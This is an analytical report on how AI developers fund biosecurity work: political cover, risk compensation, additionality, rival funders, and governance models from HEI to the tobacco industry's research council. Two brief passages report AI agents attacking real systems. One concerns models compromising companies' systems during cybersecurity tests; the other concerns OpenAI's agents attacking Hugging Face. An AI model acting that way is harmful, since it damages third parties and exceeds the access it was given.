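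OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future is in dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given the group $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. Lehane advised on setting up the group, though OpenAI says he is no longer involved. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated group Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of the four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave money to either group.

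The super PAC Leading the Future does not simply follow OpenAI. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has long opposed state AI laws, have also given it $25 million each. The super PAC spent millions opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, but later endorsed the Act.

The Brockmans' donation was about one and a half times the size of the SecureBio grant, and it went to a group that campaigns directly on AI policy. People who wanted to weaken AI rules would get more from funding a super PAC than a wastewater laboratory. Political spending can also be harder to trace than a public grant like the Foundation's to SecureBio. Futurism reports that child safety groups took the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition for a grassroots campaign, then discovered that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it.

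This timeline covers only OpenAI. Critics who want to show that it is unusual would need the same history for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, including their positions on SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal pre-emption, and their executives' donations.

### Has anyone used the grants as an argument against rules?

No company or legislator is clearly known to have cited biosecurity spending as a reason not to regulate AI models. The reported arguments against SB 1047 concerned innovation, compliance costs and the need for federal rules. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI writes that "preparedness and progress are not opposing goals" and promises to develop safeguards alongside more capable models, but it does not argue that resilience makes regulation unnecessary. The letter to Congress on DNA screening was a request for a binding law, though one that would apply to other industries.

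The lack of such a case is only weak evidence against pre-emption. A legislator who lost interest in a bill because the companies seemed responsible would not have to say why, and might not know. A company would have little to gain from making the argument openly, because doing so would confirm its critics' suspicions. Much of the money is so recent that legislators have had little time to cite it.

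New York may provide a better test once its officials start making rules under the RAISE Act. If a developer opposed a proposed testing duty by arguing that it already gives free models to biodefence agencies, that would be direct evidence that it was trying to use its spending to get lighter regulation. If officials then weakened the duty and gave the same reason, that would be evidence that the attempt had worked.

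### Kaufman's two concerns

Kaufman considered both mechanisms when he explained why SecureBio accepted the OpenAI Foundation's money. His largest concern is that OpenAI could point to the grant as proof that it is doing something, even though the Foundation made it, and so escape pressure to take costlier steps that would reduce the risk more. He asked people to reject that excuse and keep pressing OpenAI and its competitors to slow down. He thinks regulation matters even more than pressure on individual companies, because no company gains from slowing down alone.

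Kaufman also gives a reason to think the spending would provide little political cover. Many people dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction, so a company that wanted praise could do better by paying for museum visits or repairing schools after storms. Bertrand and colleagues found that political giving was most visible in education and human services, which fits this argument. But the officials, researchers and journalists who follow AI risk closely are also the people most likely to press for safeguards, and many of them care a great deal about biosecurity. Spending that impressed only them could still give a developer valuable political cover.

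Kaufman thinks the second danger, that better defences will lead developers to relax their safeguards, is real but small. In his view, the grant matters much less to a developer than its reputation, legal liability, the risk of government orders and its staff's ethics. Earlier detection would not prevent all the harm from an attack, and it covers only one of several routes to a biological disaster. He adds that anyone who opposed better defences because they might make companies careless should also favour visibly dangerous research that would frighten companies into caution. That is a good argument against rejecting defences altogether, but it doesn't show that the loss of caution is small.

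One critic told Kaufman that OpenAI was too reckless for reputation, law and morality to restrain it, and that SecureBio's work could give it licence to go further. Kaufman agreed that those restraints would not stop OpenAI doing very dangerous work, because commercial pressure and competition were stronger. But he replied that a company already moving as fast as it can has little room to speed up in response to a grant. His reply is sound if OpenAI ignores all restraint. If OpenAI weighs risks at all, it could still cut back a little on safeguards as defences improve, even under strong commercial pressure.

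### How much caution could a detector cost?

A simple model shows what the size of this effect depends on. Suppose that halving the chance of a disaster always costs the company the same amount, C. Let L be what the company itself would lose in a disaster, including lawsuits, penalties and reputation. A company that minimises its total costs adds safeguards until the next small improvement costs as much as it saves. The chance of disaster that it then accepts is:

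accepted chance = C ÷ (0.69 × L)

If C is £10 million and L is £10 billion, the company accepts a chance of about 0.14%. If L falls, the accepted chance rises in inverse proportion. A detector that cuts the damage from an outbreak by 20% may also reduce L, but only as far as the company's own losses depend on how bad the outbreak is. The table shows how much of the detector's benefit remains after any rise in the accepted chance.

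| Share of the company's loss that depends on the outbreak's size | Fall in L | Rise in the chance the company accepts | Fall in expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 20% |
| One fifth | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Half | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| All | 20% | 25% | None |

Kaufman's judgment is therefore right if a company would suffer almost as much from a small AI-assisted outbreak as from a large one. That is plausible for damage to its reputation and for government orders, since any attack traced to a chatbot would be a scandal. It is less plausible for court damages, which usually rise with the number of victims. The model also assumes that the company weighs its risks, and a company that gave no thought to biological risk would not react to a detector.

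The model also supports Kaufman's view that political cover is the greater danger, because political cover reduces only the company's losses, while a detector also reduces the public's harm. In the second row, the detector alone cuts expected harm by 17%. If the grant also earned the company enough goodwill to reduce L by a further 10%, expected harm would fall by only 7%. If goodwill reduced L by a quarter, expected harm would be 11% higher than without the grant. Few people would expect one detection grant to earn that much goodwill, but the combined effect of many announcements could be larger.

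There is no direct evidence yet that a developer has relaxed a safeguard because public defences improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's weaker refusals are not evidence of this, because SecureBio tested the model before announcing the grant, and it was not yet known whether the detection pilot worked. When SecureBio announced the grant, it gave a different reason to expect more danger: AI models had compromised other companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and abilities in biology could grow in a similar way.

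Refusal rates could provide better evidence over time. If OpenAI's rate on SecureBio's standard prompts fell after the detection system expanded, while the rates of developers that had not funded detection stayed the same, the explanation could be risk compensation or a commercial decision to serve more biologists. State laws require developers to publish their reasons when they change their frameworks, which would help to separate the two. If a developer lowered a biological safeguard, critics could check whether it cited better public defences.

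## Would anyone else have paid for this work?

If another donor would have paid for the same detector at the same time, a developer's grant changes only who gets the credit. The detector could have protected the public, or tempted developers to take less care, without that grant, so the grant has no additionality. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so anyone who estimates additionality has to make assumptions and should state them.

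### Estimating additionality

Some grants make a project happen sooner than it otherwise would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor gives $10 million for an outbreak detector. Each year there is a 0.2% chance of an outbreak that only this detector would catch early, and catching it early would save $3 billion, so a year of operation is worth $6 million on average. The detector starts work at the beginning of 2027 and newer technology replaces it at the end of 2036, so its ten years of service are worth $60 million.

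Without the donor, another funder would have paid for the same detector two years later. It would still have been replaced on the same date, so it would have run for eight years and been worth $48 million. The grant added two years of operation, worth $12 million, or 20% of the total. If the donor claimed the whole $60 million, it would report $6 of benefit for each dollar spent, when the true figure was $1.20.

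The result changes with the observer's confidence that the other funder would have come forward.

| What would have happened without the grant | Years of service added | Value added | Share of the $60m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would ever have paid | 10 | $60m | 100% |
| 70% chance of another funder two years later, 30% chance of none | 4.4 | $26.4m | 44% |
| Another funder two years later | 2 | $12m | 20% |
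| Another funder at the same time | 0 | Nothing | 0% |

The estimate more than doubles if there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have paid, so most disputes about additionality are really about that chance. The estimate also depends on the fixed replacement date. If the detector instead lasted ten years whenever it started, the grant would only move two years of protection from 2037 and 2038 to 2027 and 2028. That would be a gain only if the danger were greater, or the alternatives worse, in the earlier years.

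The other funder also still has its $10 million. If it spends the money on work worth $1.50 per dollar, the public gains another $15 million and the grant's full effect is $27 million. If the other funder is a government that cuts its biosecurity budget by $10 million instead, the effect stays at $12 million.

Ideally, an investigator would compare projects that narrowly won a developer's grant with those that narrowly lost, and count how many of the rejected projects found money elsewhere. Outsiders cannot do this yet because even the OpenAI Foundation's list of winners is incomplete. They have to rely on weaker evidence, such as who funded the recipient before, whether it had idle staff or equipment, and whether other donors were inviting applications for the same work.

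### Who else pays

The main private donor for work against extreme biological threats is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million since the programme began, five years before COVID-19. In a call for proposals with a May 2026 deadline, Coefficient Giving said it expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. Anyone could apply with a form of up to 500 words, and staff said that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask. Good applications may therefore have been scarcer than money for projects that suit this donor.

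Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Sentinel Bio, a smaller philanthropic fund focused on pandemics, supports AI and biosecurity policy work at Johns Hopkins, RAND and NTI, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their own news. NTI therefore had at least one other funder for closely related work when OpenAI chose it for a grant. Other funding from outside the AI developers includes the Hewlett Foundation's $3.4 million for a study of benchmarks and the British government's £165 million for its biosecurity initiative.

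This field also lost a funder in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange its money came from. The fund had included biosecurity among its interests. Its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had been a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide which causes do the most good. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a charity director in the movement thinks its members have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

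US federal cuts since 2025 have affected more people. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2025) reported that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative would lose 30% of its budget in 2026 and faced a $1.7 billion shortfall through 2029, largely because the United States had left the World Health Organization. That shortfall is more than six times everything Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme has given. A week later, Pandora Report described turmoil at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose vaccine advisory committee had postponed its October meeting indefinitely.

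Sentinel, a disease surveillance network unrelated to Sentinel Bio, faced possible closure after severe federal cuts when the MacArthur Foundation awarded it $100 million (Harvard Gazette, 2025). MacArthur Foundation's *Sentinel Awarded $100 Million to Prevent Pandemics* describes the award as far larger than is typical in philanthropy. The award shows that a large donor with no frontier model to sell will sometimes step in. It is weak evidence that one usually will, because MacArthur chose Sentinel through a competition for a single very large award, and other groups that lost federal money were not rescued in this way.

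Federal cuts make it more likely that a developer's grant supports work no one else would have funded, because they remove the obvious alternative funder. But if the government sees private donors taking over the work, it becomes easier for it not to resume funding.

### Outbreak detection

SecureBio's laboratory is the best evidence of a real funding gap, because the cost of supplies kept it running well below capacity. Coefficient Giving, the most likely alternative funder, already supported the work and so knew about the laboratory, but had not paid for it to run at full capacity.

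Coefficient Giving may have had too little money that year, or it may have thought that more sequencing was poor value while results took fourteen days to arrive. In the second case, the OpenAI Foundation's money is still additional, but part of it pays for something that a well-informed donor had ranked below its other options. The grant's terms partly address that worry by tying extra sequencing to faster results. SecureBio expects most of the gain in speed to come from better logistics, automation and data handling, with little new research.

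Earlier grants allow a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy recorded $3.43 million for SecureBio's detection programme, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. If Coefficient Giving had repeated that grant and nobody else had contributed, about $13.8 million of the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million, or 80%, would be additional this year. If Coefficient Giving had instead used its larger 2026 budget to give $10 million, the additional share would be 42%. That is possible but would have been a big step, since it would have committed a tenth of Coefficient Giving's planned biosecurity spending to a single group.

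Over a longer period, the additional share is probably smaller. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit with grantmaking money from Coefficient Giving, opened its first call for proposals on detecting unknown pathogens in mid-2026. SecureBio's pilot might therefore have found another backer within a year or two, as in the worked example. Because AI models are improving so quickly, getting warning a year or two earlier could still be very valuable.

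### Screening, clean air and countermeasures

Synthesis screening needs much smaller sums. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium works on agreeing which genetic sequences are dangerous, the question the June letter to Congress left open. SBRC (2026) said it had money until the end of 2026 and would have to slow down without more. Its funding came from two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio (a matching grant) and Founders Pledge (core funding), and from members' fees. A developer could probably pay a handful of staff there for less than it spends on a single press campaign, and the additionality would be high because the consortium's funding runs out so soon. Funding it would also be a cheap way for the five frontier developers to act on the letter their executives signed.

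OpenAI's known support for screening is free model access. Fourth Eon, one of the firms that use GPT-Rosalind for this purpose, also has a grant from Sentinel Bio to build tools that judge a sequence by what it does. The grant presumably pays the scientists, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed to any resulting tool. If Fourth Eon would have bought access to a similar model, OpenAI saved it some money. If no other model would do, the access may have been essential.

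Developer money looks less necessary for protective equipment and clean air, at least for research. Open Philanthropy recorded a $754,525 grant to the University of Pretoria to study far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect occupied rooms. Coefficient Giving has since made several grants for keeping airborne germs out of buildings and given general support to ProEquip, which works on protective equipment. GCBR Organization Updates also mentions Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections and is nearly four times the size of the OpenAI Foundation's whole resilience package.

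Other funders are less likely to pay for manufacturing and stockpiling than for research. A study of a mask costs thousands or millions, while enough masks for every essential worker would cost far more, and no company profits from a stockpile that sits unused. Wojciech Zaremba's resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation favours such defences, and if it paid to produce them, it could fund a lot of work that would not otherwise happen. A grant for another far-UVC study would add much less.

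Medical countermeasures are expensive and already have many payers, including governments, drug companies and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Open Philanthropy listed $2.3 million for the drug company Exscientia, $1 million for an influenza drug from Eradivir and $427,900 for antiviral research at the University of Utah. These sums are small compared with the cost of bringing a drug to market, so Open Philanthropy must have hoped that others would continue the projects.

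It is hard to show that OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio funded work that would otherwise have gone unfunded, because the other investors in the round might have found another lead investor. Anthropic's contribution is even harder to isolate. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude to screen vaccine candidates and help health workers and farmers. The Gates Foundation could have paid for such programmes without Anthropic, though perhaps with a weaker model or fewer users.

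### What only developers can give

Model evaluation differs from the other types of work because it requires access to models as well as money. Hewlett, Coefficient Giving and governments can all pay evaluators, but only the developer can let them test its unreleased or unfiltered models. Access is therefore almost entirely additional, even though it may cost the developer very little.

Only developers also have data on how people use their models, such as whether users ask for dangerous help, how often they try again after a refusal and whether suspicious accounts share a pattern. Biosecurity specialists could use this data to decide which defences to build first, but none of the large biosecurity commitments that developers have announced includes it. Privacy is one good reason for caution, and competition law may be another, since regulators can object when companies pool information about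 their customers. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, has advised the US Federal Trade Commission on changing antitrust policy so that AI companies can address biological risks.

Only an AI developer can offer its unfiltered models, early access to new ones and summaries of how they are misused. Other donors can also give a few million dollars, so a developer's money is worth most where those donors have already declined or left.

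Payments for evaluations are not always gifts, either. When OpenAI covers SecureBio's costs for testing a new model before release, it is buying safety testing for its own product, as a carmaker does when it pays for crash tests. The money is additional in the strict sense, because the test might not happen without it, but OpenAI would be neglecting its duty if it did not pay.

Other useful tests have no obvious corporate sponsor. Biological design tools, which predict or generate genetic sequences, often come from universities and nonprofits. CSIS found that only a handful have any safeguards, and recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test them, including the non-commercial ones. A chatbot company gains little by paying for these tests, so public or philanthropic money would probably add more here than it would by funding another test of a leading chatbot.

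Charities sometimes pay for things that developers need. Sentinel Bio helped start BioTrust, which is building a system for AI companies to verify their customers' identities, so that real scientists can have fuller access to biology models. Developers want such a system for both commercial and safety reasons. If they would have built one themselves, Sentinel Bio's money has replaced theirs.

### Displacement of money and staff

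Critics also worry that developers' money drives out independent donors. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation work in several of the same areas, including AI resilience, and try to compare notes. This lets each avoid paying for what the other already covers, but it also means that a grant from one may reduce a grant from the other.

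Whether this is harmful depends on where the independent money goes next. If the OpenAI Foundation takes over funding SecureBio's detection work and Coefficient Giving moves its money to clean air, the public gets more of both. If Coefficient Giving leaves biosecurity, the field has the same budget but depends more on OpenAI. There is little sign of Coefficient Giving leaving so far, since it planned to spend more and faster in 2026. It would be useful to watch whether it keeps funding SecureBio.

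A grant that no one else would have made can also end up hiring people who would have worked in biosecurity anyway. Suppose it creates ten jobs for biosecurity specialists, and six of the people hired leave public bodies that cannot replace them. The field has gained only four specialists. Pandora Report cites *Nature*'s finding that American universities were cutting PhD admissions by up to 75%, so there may soon be fewer newcomers to fill the vacancies.

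Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. He did not blame developers or philanthropies, but they are the obvious competitors for these people. The OpenAI Foundation also recruited Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on disease, from Coefficient Giving. Berger argues that people can move into government too, because philanthropy trains specialists whom regulators may later hire. That would be good, but regulators would have to offer competitive pay, and nobody has yet shown that enough people make the move.

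### AI wealth behind independent donors

If developers stopped giving, some of the donors who replaced them would have made money from the same companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly, Tuna said, to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Their foundation also gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but neither they nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

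The $500 million stake was small compared with the rest of their wealth. Forbes India put Moskovitz's own wealth at $11 billion and the foundation's at about $10 billion, so the stake added roughly 2%. Even if it rose tenfold, to $5 billion, most of their money would still be elsewhere. But that wealth is also connected to the industry, since Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, which is a frontier developer too.

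From October 2026, Coefficient Giving's standard practice is to give any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy credibly independent. The rule is strong for Coefficient Giving's own investments, but it does not cover donors who give through the organisation, which Smith describes as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

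Those donors are about to become much richer. Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that leading AI firms could generate at least $37 billion of giving a year. If 1% of that went to biosecurity, it would be $370 million, more than three times what Coefficient Giving planned for 2026. A developer's grant of a few million dollars would then be far less likely than today to fund work that no one else would have paid for.

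The forecast may be too optimistic. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares could fall in value. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, also warns that spending philanthropic money is hard. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that effective altruism, the movement likely to benefit, is still dealing with Sam Bankman-Fried's collapse.

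Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. One example is Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger said that such a group clearly would not exist without philanthropy, so the grant easily passes the additionality test. Stan is concerned about the next round of grants. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares has the most to give when the industry is booming and would have to cut back after a crash. A crash might well follow a serious accident, when demand for independent investigators would be highest.

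This dependence is looser than a contract with a developer. A retired Anthropic engineer who gives to SecureBio has no power over the group's access to the next model, and may care more about safety than the company does. MacArthur, Hewlett and governments are still safer sources of funding, because their budgets do not depend on how well a few AI companies do.

### Do developers owe the money?

Some critics think this spending is closer to an obligation than a gift. Under the polluter-pays principle from environmental law, whoever creates a hazard should pay to prevent and repair the damage. These critics argue that if AI models make biological attacks easier, developers should pay for detectors and masks, and deserve no more praise for it than a factory does for cleaning up its own waste.

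The polluter-pays principle changes the meaning of additionality. If taxpayers or Coefficient Giving would have paid for a detector anyway, a voluntary donor who pays instead has achieved little, but a polluter who pays instead has achieved the principle's aim of relieving others of a cost that was never theirs.

It is hard to work out how much the developers owe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without AI there is a 0.5% chance each year of a deliberate outbreak costing $100 billion, and that models multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.4, the factor that the pooled analysis of laboratory studies found for typical tasks. The annual chance rises to 0.7%, and the extra expected loss is $200 million a year. The extra loss is $810 million if the factor is 2.62, the top of the analysis's range. If it is 0.74, the bottom of the range, the models do no harm and the developers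 owe nothing. We can't tell from those studies which figure is right for today's models and a real attacker.

Dividing the cost among companies would be harder still. A developer with strict refusals adds less risk than one without, and a downloadable model may add risk for years after its developer stops earning money from it. Universities, publishers and DNA suppliers also make dangerous work easier, but they are not usually charged for it. Developers could add that their models help to design vaccines, but factories that make medicine must still clean up their waste, even though their products are useful too.

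Uncertainty about how much developers owe is a weak reason for them to pay nothing, since insurers price uncertain risks every day. It is a better reason not to let developers decide alone what they owe, to whom, and when they have paid enough. Paying also should not count as permission to impose the risk. A company that could make its model refuse more of the dangerous requests at little expense should do so, even if it has already paid for a detector.

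Under a strict reading, the largest known grant does not come from the polluter, because the OpenAI Foundation paid SecureBio from assets it already had to use for public purposes. If OpenAI itself had paid the $17.2 million, the Foundation would have borne about $4.5 million of the cost through its 26% stake, and the other shareholders, who have paid nothing, would have borne about $12.7 million. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund comes closer to the principle, because the company will set aside 5% of its own shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic named AI's effect on workers as one area of focus for the fund, but does not mention biosecurity.

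## Which funding arrangements limit a developer's influence?

If developers should not decide alone what they owe and to whom, someone else needs a say over the money. A funder's influence depends on who chooses the project, who controls publication, who can stop the funding and who sees the contract. A developer can give up one of these powers and keep the others. The table shows the usual pattern for six arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

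| Arrangement | Who chooses the project | Who controls publication | Who can stop the money | Who sees the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | The developer, from proposals | The recipient, unless the terms say otherwise | The developer | The two parties |
| Restricted grant, tied to one purpose | The developer sets the purpose and the recipient plans the work | The recipient, unless the terms say otherwise | The developer | The two parties |
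| Pooled fund | The fund's staff or expert panel | The grantee, under the fund's rules | Each member, for its own share | Members and grantees |
| Endowed body | Its trustees | The body itself | Nobody, once the gift is complete | Often public, for the founding documents |
| Compulsory levy | A regulator or statutory board | The regulator or board | The legislature | Mostly public |
| Tax-funded testing | A government agency | The agency | Ministers or the legislature | Partly public, with secret sections |

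Restricting a grant can keep a developer's money away from the people who test its models, as SecureBio's internal separation is meant to do, but it also lets the developer decide which work grows. An unrestricted grant leaves that choice to the recipient, but the money then reaches every team, including any that evaluates the donor.

Pooling developers' money protects a grantee that criticises one company. If five developers paid equally into a fund and one left in anger, the grantees would lose 20% of their money instead of all of it. Pooling gives much less protection to a grantee whose findings support strict rules for the whole industry, because all five would have a reason to leave. The AI Safety Fund has this weakness, though less so because it also has philanthropic backers.

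Governments can run pooled funds too. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international coalition that pays for research on keeping AI systems under control. It offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). One of its expert advisers, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A fund that took money from OpenAI would need a rule about whether he could advise on its grants.

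An endowment gives a body the most freedom but requires the most money. At an annual spending rate of 4%, the body would need $430 million to spend each year what the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio for about one year's work. The endowment must also be held in assets whose value does not depend on the companies the body studies, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

### The Health Effects Institute

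The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is an American nonprofit that has studied the health effects of vehicle emissions since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry, which often disagree about how strict emissions rules should be, jointly pay for its main programme. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined HEI's structure, internal controls and credibility when 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers were contributing.

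Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) approve its board members, but no member may have ties to a sponsor. The board appoints one committee to choose and oversee studies and another to review the results (HEI, *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030*, 2025). Government and industry contribute balanced amounts and renew their support every five years. HEI publishes all results of the research it funds, with the underlying data where privacy allows, and never recommends policies.

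Neither side can choose individual projects. The EPA awards the Health Effects Institute (HEI) a single overall grant and leaves HEI's director to set up the studies, according to the EPA's *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*. Sponsors may comment on a draft call for proposals, but they cannot apply for money or take part in funding decisions. HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from both committees. These employees may still visit laboratories, review special reports or join panels that advise on new technology but have no say over studies.

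The hardest test of this system concerned two studies that linked air pollution to early death. Eight Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 people in six American cities. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. A much larger study, using American Cancer Society data, found a similar link, and the EPA relied on both when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. The Harvard team had promised to keep participants' health records private, so critics accused the EPA of basing regulation on "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* notes that the findings would be costly for power plant operators.

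HEI had the studies checked without publishing anyone's records. It commissioned an independent team under the statistician Daniel Krewski, which audited a sample of the original data, recalculated the published results and tried other statistical models to see whether the link between fine particles and mortality disappeared. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reported that the recalculated figures were very close to the originals and that the link held up. It also reported complications, including a weaker effect among better-educated people and an association between sulphur dioxide and deaths. In 2009 HEI published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data, which put the risk of death from heart disease much higher than scientists had thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution*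 (2009).

Vehicle makers had therefore helped to pay for research that strengthened the case for regulating pollution. This is good evidence that industry money can support unwelcome findings if the industry doesn't control it. But power plants bore much of the cost of the particle rules, so the vehicle makers had less to lose than one might assume. They also shared control with a regulator that would have noticed any attempt to bury the result. A developer that funds biosecurity research on its own has no partner to provide that check.

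### The Council for Tobacco Research

The American cigarette companies also promised independence. In January 1954, after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, they published a newspaper advertisement called *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. In it they announced a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge. They hired Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had run the country's main cancer charity. An advisory board of outside scientists reviewed grant applications, and most grantees published freely.

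The Council looked independent, and many of the scientists it funded were. Most of the Council-funded scientists K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed for a 1991 paper agreed that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies could tolerate this because much of the money went to general research on the biology of disease, which did little to settle whether cigarettes were dangerous. They could also point to the Council as proof that they were looking for the answer, while Little told the public for years that nobody had established the cause of lung cancer.

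From the 1960s, the companies' lawyers also bypassed the advisory board by choosing "special projects" themselves, looking for research and expert witnesses that would help in court and in Congress. Freddy Homburger, whose hamsters had developed cancer after breathing smoke, said that Council representatives pressed him to avoid the word "cancer" and threatened his future funding.

Tobacco companies agreed to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research in their 1998 settlement with 46 states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public and had used the Council to do so.

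On paper, the Council had a respected director, an expert board and grantees who could publish, as HEI does. But the Council's sponsors all wanted the same answer, their lawyers could spend money outside the advisory board's control, and the industry could cite the Council's existence as an argument. HEI addresses each of these weaknesses through its public funding, its control over all its studies and its ban on policy positions.

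There is no evidence that an AI developer has behaved like the tobacco companies. Developers have also warned the public about biological risks from their own models, while cigarette makers denied that smoking was harmful. The Council's history is mainly a warning that having an advisory board proves little unless outsiders know which spending the board does not control.

### Who will control the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab?

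The Cabinet Office wants the AI Biosecurity Lab to be an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to move as fast as a company. However, Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. By mid-November 2026, the government did not appear to have named a director or published the lab's rules.

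| Question | HEI | What the UK government has published about the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the governing board? | People whom sponsors approve but who have no ties to them | No names or appointment rules |
| Who chooses the studies? | A research committee | Not stated |
| Can sponsors' staff serve on committees? | Not on those that choose or judge studies | An advisory committee will include expertise from industry, with no exclusions stated |
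| Who controls publication? | HEI, which publishes all results | Not stated |
| Where does the money come from? | Balanced government and industry contributions | £100m of public money and up to £200m in company commitments |
| Who can stop the money? | Each sponsor, when its five-year support ends | Not stated |

An early announcement would not normally include all of this, so the gaps are not signs of bad faith. The government promised details of the scientific advisory committee "in due course", and the committee's powers will matter more than its membership. HEI lets sponsors' employees advise on new technology because those advisers cannot choose studies. OpenAI or Anthropic staff could advise the lab in the same way without much risk, but they should have no vote on a study that compares their company's model with a competitor's.

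The companies' contributions are easier to withdraw than cash the lab already holds, since OpenAI can end a user's access to Rosalind Biodefense. The Cabinet Office has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic could withdraw support early, or for what reasons. Even if neither company threatened to withdraw, the lab's scientists would know their work depended on continued access and might hesitate to publish a finding that either company's model gave unsafe advice.

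The lab could keep a cash reserve in case a company withdrew its credits. Suppose it used 70% of one company's £100 million in credits over five years, or £14 million a year. A £14 million reserve would buy a year of similar service from a competitor while the lab changed its systems. Covering both companies would take £28 million, more than a quarter of the public money, which the lab could not then spend on scientists or equipment. It would cost less to negotiate a contract with a minimum term, several months' notice and a short list of permitted reasons for withdrawal. The list could include a security breach but should exclude publication of an unwelcome finding.

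The lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the rules for AI-designed medicines. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both develop AI for biology, so the lab could give them indirect access to a regulator whose decisions affect the value of their products. If the lab published its advice to the regulator and named any company staff who contributed, others could challenge that advice.

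The Freedom of Information Act does not automatically cover an independent non-profit, so the public may not be able to use it to request the lab's records. They can request records from the AI Security Institute, which the government cites as a model, because it is part of a government department. Ministers could make the lab's funding agreements public anyway, and this would be simplest to do before the companies sign them.

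### What independence costs

Independent review takes time. Before funding a study, HEI collects views on research needs, calls for proposals, sends applications to outside experts and then to its research committee, and gets its board's approval. Peer reviewers and a second committee examine the finished work, and some studies also get an outside audit. By July 2000 HEI had supported more than 200 projects in about twenty years. Its reanalysis of the Harvard study appeared seven years after the original and three years after the EPA had acted on it.

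AI evaluators work to much shorter deadlines. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 before its release, and a committee that met every three months usually could not approve funding in that time. An independent fund could approve evaluators and standard tests in advance and have its committees review the results afterwards. This would be faster but would suit routine tests better than new ones.

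Independence can also reduce evaluators' access to models. Researchers who study exhaust fumes can buy a car, but AI evaluators depend on developers for unreleased and unfiltered models. A body that refused all support from developers could be limited to testing public versions, after millions of people had started using them.

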